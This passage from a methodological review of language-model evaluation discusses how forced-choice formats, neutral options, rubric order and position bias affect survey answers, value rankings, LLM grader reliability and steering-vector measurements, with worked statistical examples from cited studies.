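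This test did not let the models decline, because the prompt told them to take a clear stance. The one-way switch also looks more like an answering habit than a change of politics. The "agree" options came last in the multiple-choice list, and Röttger and colleagues did not vary the order. They report that both models moved to the right and towards libertarianism in free text, but if a model simply disagrees more often, the direction it moves depends on how the propositions are worded.

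*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the fixed format as a consistent basis for comparing many models, and cites evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. The results of Röttger and colleagues partly support this. Both models stayed on the libertarian left under ten wordings of the multiple-choice question. But GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions across those wordings, so its position on any one issue is much less certain than its overall political leaning.

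A forced choice can also produce survey results from a model whose answers have little to do with the questions. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey, on subjects such as sex, income and health insurance, and read the answers from the probabilities of the option labels. With the options in their original order, the answers depended heavily on a preference for the label A. When the researchers averaged over different orders, models of all sizes that had only learned to continue text gave nearly uniform answers to every question. Models trained to follow instructions varied more, but even GPT-4, which came closest to the census, was closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

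This finding undermines claims about which groups a model represents. A model that splits its answers evenly on every yes-or-no question will seem to represent a group that splits 55 to 45 better than a group that splits 80 to 20, even though it has no connection with either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found this pattern on opinion surveys, where models appeared most similar to the groups whose answers were most evenly spread.

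An even split may mean that a model is indifferent, but it can also come from the model always giving the same letter, as with the locked dilemmas in the crossed experiments.

### Stated and revealed preferences

A model may rank honesty above privacy when asked in the abstract, but protect privacy in a concrete case. Researchers call the first a stated preference and the second a revealed preference, although the "revealed" choices usually come from written dilemmas rather than real actions. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the apparent gap depends on whether the model may decline to choose.

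Mahajan and colleagues tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity. For the stated ranking, they asked about every pair of values in both orders and ranked the values by the share of comparisons each one won. For the revealed ranking, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system, such as one monitoring a clinical trial, must choose between two actions. Earlier researchers had labelled each action with the values that support it. Each choice counted as a win for the values supporting the chosen action and a loss for those supporting the other. They turned these wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

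They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. If dᵢ is the difference between a value's places in the two rankings and n is the number of values, then, without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σᵢ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)].

The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With 16 values, unrelated rankings have an average correlation of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.26, so a correlation of 0.2 for one model could easily arise by chance.

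In the expanded version of each question, the model could also answer that the two options were equal or that it depends. Mahajan and colleagues left these neutral answers out of both rankings.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
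| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama, the root-mean-square distance between a value's two ranks fell from 5.8 places to 3.6. The dilemmas and the way the model answered them were the same in both cases.

### How dropping answers raises a correlation

An invented example shows how the correlation can rise without any change in preferences. An evaluator asks a model to compare each pair of truthfulness, privacy and creativity ten times. The model has a firm preference in four of the ten trials and almost none in the other six, where a forced choice would depend on some habit of answering.

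| Pair | Firm answers | Weak answers | Score if forced | Score without weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness or privacy | 4 for truthfulness | 6 for privacy | 4–6 | 4–0 |
| Truthfulness or creativity | 4 for truthfulness | 6 for creativity | 4–6 | 4–0 |
| Privacy or creativity | 4 for privacy | 6 for creativity | 4–6 | 4–0 |

If the model must choose, creativity wins 12 of its 20 comparisons (60%), privacy 10 (50%) and truthfulness 8 (40%). If the model can answer "it depends" when its preference is weak and the evaluator drops those answers, truthfulness wins all 8 of its remaining comparisons, privacy wins 4 of 8 and creativity wins none. If the dilemmas rank truthfulness first, privacy second and creativity third, dropping those answers raises the correlation between the two rankings from −1 to +1, although the model's preferences are the same.

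Dropping weak answers can also lower the correlation. If the dilemmas had ranked creativity first and truthfulness last, the correlation would have fallen from +1 to −1. The rise that Mahajan and colleagues found therefore suggests that models' firm answers to abstract questions predict their choices in dilemmas better than their weak answers do. But the higher correlation covers only the comparisons that a model decided, which in the example were 12 answers out of 30. In the experiment, the models gave neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of the abstract questions.

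Two other changes could have contributed. The forced version reproduced an earlier protocol whose questions varied in wording, whereas Mahajan and colleagues wrote five closely matched templates for the expanded version. Those templates reversed the order of the two values but always listed "equal" as option C and "depends" as option D, so a model that favours D regardless of its content would look undecided. An evaluator could check for this by rotating all four options.

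### When the dilemmas also allow "it depends"

The low correlations in the last row of the table are hard to interpret because some models rarely made a choice. The 8-billion-parameter Mistral models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models with more than 99% neutral answers, but a model with 98% would have passed with only 60 decided dilemmas from which to rank 16 values. For such a model, a correlation near zero may reflect a lack of data rather than a conflict between what the model endorses and what it chooses.

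The meaning of "it depends" is also unclear in these dilemmas. If an AI system finds a false entry in a trial's records and can't decide whether to report it, the entry goes unreported, so declining to choose has the same effect as choosing not to report it. But someone asked in the abstract whether truthfulness or protection takes priority can reasonably answer that it varies from case to case.

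When only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, more capable models had higher correlations (ρ = 0.58 across 16 models, p = 0.02). With forced choice throughout, there was no such relation (ρ = −0.2, p = 0.47). Whether a researcher finds that consistency improves with capability can therefore depend on whether the abstract questions include two extra options. The positive result is also uncertain, because an ordinary linear correlation on the same 16 models was 0.42, which chance could explain (p = 0.11).

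Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by giving each model its own stated ranking and telling it to follow that order strictly in the dilemmas. This helped a few models a little and made many worse, including all the Claude models. The instruction put all 16 values in a strict order, including pairs that the model had declined to rank, so it may have gone beyond what the models had stated.

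Other experiments find weak links between models' answers to questionnaires and their answers in context. Didenko and colleagues cite a benchmark called STONIC, in which the median rank correlation between a model's values on a questionnaire and in free-text completions of situations was 0.04. They also cite a study in which correlations between models' stated values and their behaviour in a donation task were below 0.3.

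### Scales and open answers

A scale lets a model express a mild preference or none. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, such as freedom of movement during a natural disaster, and translated them into seven other languages. Eleven models rated the restrictions from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse), with 3 as neutral. Separately, they responded in a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 rated on the same scale.

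The researchers compared the full score distributions as well as the averages, because neutral and divided answers can have the same average. A model that always gives a 3 has the same average as one that gives a 1 half the time and a 5 the other half. How closely the two formats matched varied greatly between models. The match was poor for Llama 3.3 70B in every language and good for two Qwen models.

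Samway and colleagues also asked four people to judge 20 of the scenarios. No model's ratings on the scale differed significantly from theirs, but the open answers of nine of the eleven models did, mostly by endorsing restrictions more often. A model could look well aligned on a questionnaire and still justify restrictions more often than people do in conversation.

The evidence for that is thin, though. With only 20 scenarios, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference on the scale. Part of the difference in open answers may also come from the grading. Two people who scored 100 of the paragraphs gave the same number only 56% of the time, although 95% of their scores were within one point of each other. It is evidently hard to distinguish rejecting a restriction with exceptions from accepting it with conditions.

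Some questions have an answer key that shows when a neutral answer is correct. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) uses 360 questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes. Half give too little information to identify the person in question, so the correct answer is "undetermined". The other half give enough information, as in an example where a girl finds a maths class too easy and a boy is scared of failing because maths is too hard. The question is who is bad at maths, and the correct answer is the boy.

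| Model | Three options | Agreement that the boy is bad at maths (1 to 5) | Open answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | Undetermined | 1 | The boy |
| Llama 8B | The girl | 3 | Neither |
| Mistral 7B | The boy | 2 | The information does not directly show it |

Gemma is right only in the open answer and Mistral only with the three options. An evaluator could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on the format, though one item isn't enough to tell which format works best. Across the full set of questions and a second set from opinion surveys, Merzlyakova and colleagues found that the format changed the measured bias substantially, sometimes enough to reverse rankings. The three models have only 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the effect may be weaker in leading models.

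Another problem with the scaled version is that it has no option for "undetermined". The researchers treated ratings near the midpoint as its equivalent, but someone who thinks the text doesn't identify either child might strongly disagree both that the boy is bad at maths and that the girl is. Their caution could then be mistaken for firm opinions about each child.

### When forced choices are consistent

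Forced choices can produce stable patterns. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, Saim and Jiang (2026) gave five models 500 everyday scenarios and asked them to choose, as each of 50 fictional characters, whether to fake an emotion, change the feeling itself before responding (deep acting), or express the original feeling openly. Saim and Jiang described the characters' personalities either with ratings by people or with questionnaires that the models had filled in as the characters. Deep acting was the most common choice in eight of the ten combinations of model and description, with shares ranging from about 39% to 61%.

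The preference therefore does not depend on one model or one way of describing a character. But all ten combinations used the same three printed responses, which GPT-5.4 had written. Different models could favour its deep-acting responses just because they sounded the most sensible. These choices also can't show how often a model would have suggested deep acting on its own.

One way to test a forced preference without a neutral option is to make one side better. If a model would rather fund a clinic for 100 patients than a library, it should also choose the clinic if it treats 200. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, in both orders. They counted a model's choices as coherent if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.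 Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 was coherent in 41.3% of cases, the Mini version in 54.1% and the Nano version in 25.3%. Reasoning raised these figures to 58.6%, 74.3% and 58.2%.

The test is strict, since one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. But a model that always answers "A" still passes, because it chooses every version exactly half the time. So the score is informative only if the evaluator also checks that the model responds to the improvements at all.

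Forcing a choice is easier to justify when the aim is to predict a choice that someone really made. For the survey predictions described earlier, Ahnert and colleagues compared restricting the model to the valid options with letting it write freely and then classify its own text. The restricted method scored only 0.02 to 0.03 higher on the three election surveys, and free writing scored 0.02 higher on a survey of social attitudes. In the larger models, each method's answers stayed similar when the order or labels of the options changed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the restricted method scored 0.74 and free writing 0.76, compared with 0.27 for first-token probabilities.

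Ahnert and colleagues also had models state a probability for every option. This method best matched the distribution of answers within groups of respondents. It lets a model express doubt without leaving the question unanswered, but it can't separate every kind of doubt. A model that gives two parties 50% each may consider them equally likely or may have no basis for a prediction.

### Asking before acting

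An AI agent can usefully decline to decide, for example by asking when it isn't sure whether its user wants a file permanently deleted. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten models scenarios with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The models could act, ask for permission, request missing information or refuse.

Pochampally presented 48 of the scenarios in five formats: the original menu, the same menu with its options in varied order, a shorter version, a version worded like a policy, and an open question without labels. The table shows the largest change from the original menu in how often each model chose to act. The last two columns compare how often models asked for permission when judging a proposed action and when carrying out the task with simulated tools.

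| Model | Largest change in acting | Format with that change | Asked when judging | Asked when using tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.2 points | Policy wording | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3 | Policy wording | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.3 | Policy wording | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.7 | Policy wording | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17.1 | Policy wording | 40.0% | 6.7% |
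| Qwen 3.6 27B | 17.5 | No labels | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 23.8 | No labels | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.0 | Policy wording | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.5 | Policy wording | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.5 | Policy wording | 10.0% | 0.4% |

Removing the labels caused the largest change in only two models, and technical errors spoiled many of Qwen's open answers. The table shows that removing the labels changed Opus 4.8's rate of acting by at most 4.2 points and Sol's and Luna's by at most 8.3, so their overall willingness to act largely persisted. These are net changes, so a model could have reversed its decision in individual scenarios if the reversals balanced out. The upper limits for the two GPT-OSS models are too high to support much of a conclusion.

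(The reported number of open answers does not fit the design. Ten models, 48 scenarios and five trials should give 2,400 answers, but Pochampally reports 1,440, which would match three trials.)

All ten models asked less often when they had to do the work themselves, even though they could always ask. Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. This is the best evidence here that a neutral or cautious option can attract answers that a model would not give in actual use. The cause is unclear because, in the tool version, Pochampally also hid the proposed action, left out any mention of permission and had the models construct the action themselves.

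Sometimes a model that asks a question has already chosen an action and needs only approval. When a model stopped to ask a simple permission question, Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action," and the model then acted in 117 of 120 cases. When the model had asked about timing, a plain yes led to action only a third of the time, because yes doesn't answer a question about when to act.

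When a model answers "it depends", evaluators could supply the missing fact and ask again. If the model then chooses, and chooses differently when the fact changes, its first answer reflected a conditional preference that a forced choice would have hidden. If it answers "it depends" whatever the facts, the evaluator has learned little about its values but something about how it will behave. Whether to force a choice after that depends on the model's intended use. An assistant that can return the decision to its user should be allowed to do so in the test, but a system that must either report a false entry or leave it unreported should have to choose.

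## Checks on the graders of free text

In free text, a model can hedge, refuse, or raise a point that none of the listed options mentions. But the grader, usually another language model, still has to choose between "correct" and "incorrect", give a score from 1 to 5, or pick the better of two answers, so order, labels and wording can affect the grade, as they can affect answers in forced choice.

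### Four grading tasks

The risk of error depends on what the evaluator asks the grader to do. In transcription, the grader records a decision that the reply already states. If a reply to the trolley problem ends with "I would pull the lever", the grader only has to write down "pull". The two models that transcribed decisions in Huang's moral experiment agreed almost perfectly.

In reference matching, the grader checks whether a reply means the same as a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues found that good models do this about as well as people when a question has a single correct answer.

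In rubric scoring, the grader compares a reply with a written description of each score. A rubric for the seasons question might give 5 points for a full explanation and 3 for naming Earth's tilt without explaining its effect. In pairwise grading, the grader sees two replies and picks the better one. Both methods require the grader to weigh qualities such as completeness and clarity against each other, and two careful people could weigh them differently.

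### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

To check a grader, evaluators usually have people grade some of the same replies. Raw agreement is the share of replies on which the person and the grader give the same verdict. It can be high by luck if most replies deserve the same verdict, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa as well:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if the two gave their verdicts independently, each in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. In these two invented tests, a person and a model each grade 100 replies.

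| | Balanced test | Lopsided test |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the reply | 45 | 90 |
| Only the person passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the grader passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Both fail it | 45 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the lopsided test, the person and the grader each pass 95 of the 100 replies, so chance alone gives 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% agreement. The grader agrees with the person 90% of the time, but it passes every reply that the person failed. A grader that passed everything unread would score higher, with 95% agreement and a kappa of zero.

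Kappa can also be too low when one verdict dominates. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026), two people compared 100 pairs of answers in which one answer was slightly more specific. They agreed on 96 pairs, but both preferred the more specific answer in only one. If their four disagreements were evenly split, kappa would be 0.31. The paper instead reports measures such as PABAK, which sets chance agreement between two verdicts at 50% however common each verdict is. PABAK is 0.92 for these two people, but it would also be 0.80 for the grader that missed every failure in the lopsided test. Publishing the counts for all four combinations of verdicts avoids the problem.

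Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 graders with people's preferences on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot replies. Raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance, but chance can explain only part of it, because 85% agreement would still give a kappa of 0.70 if two verdicts were equally common. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, which probably explains the rest of the gap.

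A high correlation with human scores isn't enough either. A grader that scores every reply two points below the human mark correlates perfectly with the human marks but fails replies that people would pass. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 graders and found that 36 had correlations of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 also passed a kappa test based on how well people agree with one another (0.80 on average). For its German law questions, *BenGER* (2026) therefore reports the average size of the grader's errors and the kappa at the pass mark alongside correlations.

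All these figures depend on whose judgments the grader is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a grader that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

### How reliability varies with the task

Norman and colleagues' best grader had a kappa of only 0.51 on MT-Bench, where the standard is human preference. On JudgeBench, where one reply in each pair is objectively correct, the graders' kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. A grader that predicts preferences well may therefore be poor at finding errors.

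The wording of the grading prompt also matters more for some tasks than for others. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 graders 880 items, each with two instructions that had the same meaning but different wording. It also repeated each instruction unchanged to measure how often a grader disagreed with itself anyway. If a grader gives the same verdict on 99% of repeats but on only 90% of reworded requests, rewording has lowered agreement by 9 percentage points.

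| Task | Possible answers | Agreement lost through rewording | Best grader's accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this statement true? | Yes or no | 5.7 points | 96.0% | 50.0% |
| How coherent is this summary? | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points | 45.2% | 34.8% |
| Which passage is more relevant? | A or B | 3.4 points | 89.9% | 50.0% |
| Which reply did people prefer? | A or B | 4.5 points | 89.2% | 50.0% |

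Coherence ratings are the least stable, partly because a five-point scale allows more possible verdicts. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high (4 or 5) and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points, still the largest of the four. The average losses of 3 or 4 points on the two pairwise tasks are harder to generalise because several graders came from the same company. After accounting for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could not establish that these two losses exceeded 2 points, which they had set as the smallest meaningful effect.

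(The averages leave out cases where a grader agreed with itself on fewer than 90% of repeats. Such a grader can look insensitive to wording because it has little agreement left to lose.)

Reliability can vary just as much between criteria in the same rubric. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared graders with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The majority verdict of three graders had an overall kappa of 0.74, but kappa was 0.97 on whether the reply failed to refer the user to help and 0.34 on whether it embellished what the user had said.

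### Swapping the order of two answers

Evaluators can test a pairwise grader for position bias without human labels, because swapping two answers can't change which one is better. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from The Guardian, which gave 1,200 pairs of summaries. Four graders compared every pair in both orders. The researchers also varied whether the article came before or after the summaries in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the verdict depended on the order of the summaries.

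| | Article first, forced choice | Article first, "equal" allowed | Summaries first, forced choice | Summaries first, "equal" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0 | 37.7 | 45.9 | 42.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.1 | 39.2 | 48.6 | 57.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.2 | 38.6 | 23.7 | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2 | 69.8 | 32.7 | 30.8 |

Under forced choice, swapping the two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts. These reversals were not random, though a grader choosing at random would reverse 50%. With the article first, DeepSeek chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of the pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. With the summaries first, it tended to choose the second. In seven of the eight combinations of grader and layout, the grader favoured the summary next to the article. A grader's preference for the first answer may therefore disappear or reverse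 when the evaluator rearranges the prompt.

The summaries were similar in content and length, so reversals would probably be rarer for answers that differ clearly in quality. Zarei and colleagues had made the lengths similar because the longer summary was winning 74% of the decided comparisons. Afterwards, it won 57%. Swapping the order would not have revealed this preference, because it doesn't change which summary is longer.

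Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 questions (p = 0.024) and GPT-4.1-mini on 17, which could be due to chance. The GPT-4o-mini result is hard to interpret. Yagubyan treats the answers labelled A as the first answers, but GPT-4o-mini had written all of them, so it may have preferred its own work. The paper also says the order was random, in which case A would not always have come first.

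In Norman and colleagues' much larger test on MT-Bench, GPT-4o-mini had a mild position bias, choosing the answer in one position about 55% of the time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were strongly biased, choosing one position 69% and 63% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 chose the two positions almost equally often. Both strongly biased graders still scored above 0.95 for giving the same verdict when a request was repeated. Repeating a request can't reveal position bias, because a grader that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict every time.

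Repeating the grading is still useful for interpreting a swap test, because some reversals are noise. At the default randomness setting, about 14% of the verdicts in Yagubyan's test differed from the grader's majority verdict. At temperature zero, the figure was 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

### What "equal" changes

Allowing the answer "equal" made verdicts depend more on the order of the summaries in six of Zarei and colleagues' eight settings. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's outright reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, but on another 26.4% of pairs it picked a winner in one order and answered "equal" in the other. DeepSeek, also with the article first, answered "equal" on only one of the 1,200 pairs, but adding the option still changed its choices between the two summaries, and its reversals rose from 53.2% to 69.8%.

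The option to answer "equal" worked better when the graders first wrote an analysis of both summaries and then judged consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency separately. Adding the analysis and the option to separate judgments reduced their dependence on the order of the summaries by 44% to 65%. But the graders answered "equal" in both orders for more than half of the comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders for only 9% to 29%. Zarei and colleagues had no human verdicts, so we can't tell how many of the ties were right.

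Zhao and colleagues show that graders can call a tie when one answer is better. They were studying graders' preference for answers that display sources and citations, even when the citations add nothing. Stricter instructions to ignore citations stopped graders from preferring worse answers that had them, but also led graders to call a tie on some pairs where people had confirmed a real difference in the reasoning. A two-step method avoided most of these wrong ties. A model first rewrote both answers without the citation formatting, keeping any gaps in their support, and the grader then compared the rewritten versions. The grader picked the better answer in at least 96.5% of the pairs with a confirmed difference.

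### The place of a score in the rubric

A rubric is also a list of options, and Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that graders favour scores in certain positions on that list. They tested six open models on four sets of texts, using rubrics that described the scores 1 to 5. Human scores are rarely spread evenly over the scale, so a grader that often gives a 4 may be right. Xu and colleagues used a method they call balanced permutation to separate a preference for a score from a preference for its position.

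The grader scores each text ten times, with the possible scores listed in a different order each time. Five prompts use rotations of the ascending list (12345, 23451 and so on) and five use rotations of the descending list (54321, 43215 and so on). Each score appears twice in each position, so a grader with no position bias should choose each position 20% of the time, whatever scores it tends to give. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B's choices were nearly even.

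The corrected score is the average of the ten scores. Xu and colleagues compared it with the average from ten runs in the ordinary order, using two sets of texts that people had also scored. Balanced permutation increased the correlation with the human scores by 0.02 to 0.08 in 8 of the 12 combinations of grader and dataset, and made no detectable difference in the other 4.

Exact balance contributed little to this gain. Ten random orders did about as well as the balanced ones, with correlations within 0.015 of theirs. GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position bias to correct, also gained slightly on the news summaries. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging over different prompts. Three orders gave about 70% of the gain and five gave 87%, while repeating the ordinary order ten times gave 8%.

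The top-rated answer can change even when the correlation changes little. When Xu and colleagues ranked four replies to the same prompt, switching from the ordinary order to balanced permutation changed the top-rated reply for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, since repeated runs in one order usually give the same whole-number score.

Rotating the scores also does not remove another order effect. When one prompt asks for scores on several criteria, a criterion's position in the list can change its score. The largest shift was 0.80 points on the five-point scale, for Qwen3.5-9B. Telling the graders to ignore the order of the scores barely changed the position bias, but showing them worked examples at both ends of the scale reduced it by about a third.

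### Score labels and reference answers

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) changed other parts of the grading prompt. They reversed or shuffled the rubric, replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, and added a reference answer marked as worth 5 points. The table gives the percentage of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, one of their benchmarks.

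| | Rubric from 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters E to A | Roman numerals | Reference worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 33.0 | 36.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 35.4 |

A changed score is not necessarily worse. The full-mark reference changed the most scores for every grader except Qwen3-8B, but it also gave some of the closest matches with human scores. Reversing the rubric changed almost a quarter of GPT-4o's scores and raised their correlation with human scores from 0.57 to 0.58. References marked as worth 1 to 4 points were riskier, because several graders then tended to give the reply the same score as the reference.

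Li and colleagues recommend unconventional formats such as descending rubrics or letter grades. Their results don't support a general rule, since the format that helped one grader often hurt another. It would be safer to test a few formats against human scores for each grader, and then keep the chosen one fixed.

### Checks that make a free-text result credible

The most important check is to have people grade a sample of replies without knowing the grading model's verdicts. The sample should include enough replies with the rarer verdict and cover every model under comparison. If evaluators oversample the rarer verdict, they need to weight the results before calculating agreement for the whole test. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) used GPT-4o to score free-text answers and collected human annotations for 470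 outputs spread across models, datasets and verdicts.

A grader needs to be checked separately on each model's replies, as an invented example shows. Suppose a grader passes 95% of good replies and 20% of bad ones. If 60% of one model's replies are good and 80% of another's are, the grader passes 65% of the first model's replies and 80% of the second's, so a 20-point lead shrinks to 15. If the grader instead passes 40% of the weaker model's bad replies because of their style, the lead shrinks to 7. The grader's overall agreement with people could be high in both cases.

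Evaluators should also report how many replies they could not grade, and why. In JudgeSense, Claude Sonnet refused 24.7% of the requests to compare passages and gave an unreadable verdict on another 22.4%. Most other graders refused none. If a fifth of the replies have no verdict and 80% of the rest pass, the true pass rate could be from 64% to 84%. The model being tested may also refuse to answer, and evaluators should count those refusals separately. Ibrahim and colleagues excluded refusals from most of their tests but counted them as correct when the question invited disinformation.

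Evaluators need to run pairwise grading with the answers in both orders to detect a grader that favors one position. An earlier version of JudgeSense, which its authors withdrew, always put the correct answer first, so a grader that always chose the first answer looked perfect. For rubrics, evaluators can run the same check by listing the scores in a few different orders. For transcription or matching against a list of options, they can reorder the options shown to the grader.

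A second grader from another model family can reveal the first grader's quirks. Yagubyan's two graders, both from OpenAI, agreed on 22 of 29 questions (kappa 0.51), so about a quarter of the outcomes depended on which grader was used. Zarei and colleagues' graders ranked the four summarising models similarly but often disagreed on individual pairs, with kappas between 0.29 and 0.52.

Agreement between graders can't show that they are right, because they may share an error. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two graders' errors, then k graders carry about as much information as

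k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

independent ones. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.391, that is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. The graders' majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single grader. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas Kohli calculates that nine independent graders would almost never be unanimously wrong. (Some of these errors may be defensible, since Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed.)

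Graders from different companies can share a bias as well as isolated mistakes. Zhao and colleagues built pairs of answers with identical content, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-5.5 preferred the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. When all three choose the cited answer, their agreement looks like independent confirmation that it is better. Zhao and colleagues could recognise the error only because they already knew the right verdict.

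## Whether interventions and predictions hold under a second readout

When two readouts of the same model disagree, the evaluator often has nothing else to compare them with. One option is to change the model deliberately and check whether the change appears in both readouts. Another is to have the model predict something people later did, such as whether customers used a coupon, and check the predictions from both readouts against the record, which is the same whichever readout is used.

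Deliberately changing a model gives weaker evidence than a record does, because the evaluator knows what they changed but not how the model's behaviour should have changed as a result. An effect that appears under both readouts probably isn't an artefact of either, but if it appears under only one, the evaluator still has to find out why.

### Steering and the gap between two option scores

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. In steering, researchers add another list of numbers, a steering vector, to the activations at one layer while the model runs. This can shift the model's behaviour without retraining.

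To build a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), researchers take many two-option questions. They run each question once with the sycophantic answer appended and once with the other answer, and record the activations at the answer both times. The vector is the average difference:

v = (1/N) × Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations for question i with the sycophantic answer and with the other one. Researchers then add λ × v while the model answers new questions. A positive λ should make the model more sycophantic and a negative λ less so.

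Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect with logits, the raw scores that a model gives tokens before converting them to probabilities. If option A shows the target behaviour, the measure is

logit difference = logit(A) − logit(B).

This equals the log-odds of A when only the two letters are considered. Tan and colleagues computed it at seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope measures how strongly the vector moves the model.

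Tan and colleagues relied on multiple choice because steering is hard to measure objectively in free text, and because earlier work had found that the two usually agree. Across 40 sets of questions, they randomised which letter stood for the target behaviour, but the slope still often depended heavily on that letter. Some behaviours were easier to steer when the target was A and others when it was B. In several sets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions.

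Comparing steered with unsteered answers removes ordinary label bias. Suppose a preference for A adds 1 to the logit difference when the target is A and subtracts 1 when it is B. If steering moves the difference from 1 to 3 in the first case and from −1 to 1 in the second, the change is 2 in both. Tan and colleagues found cases where the effect of steering itself depended on the letter, more like a change of 2 with one letter and 0 with the other. Counterbalancing would give an average change of 1, which matches neither case. They suspect that such vectors partly capture features of the answer format instead of the behaviour.

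### Comparing steering methods in both formats

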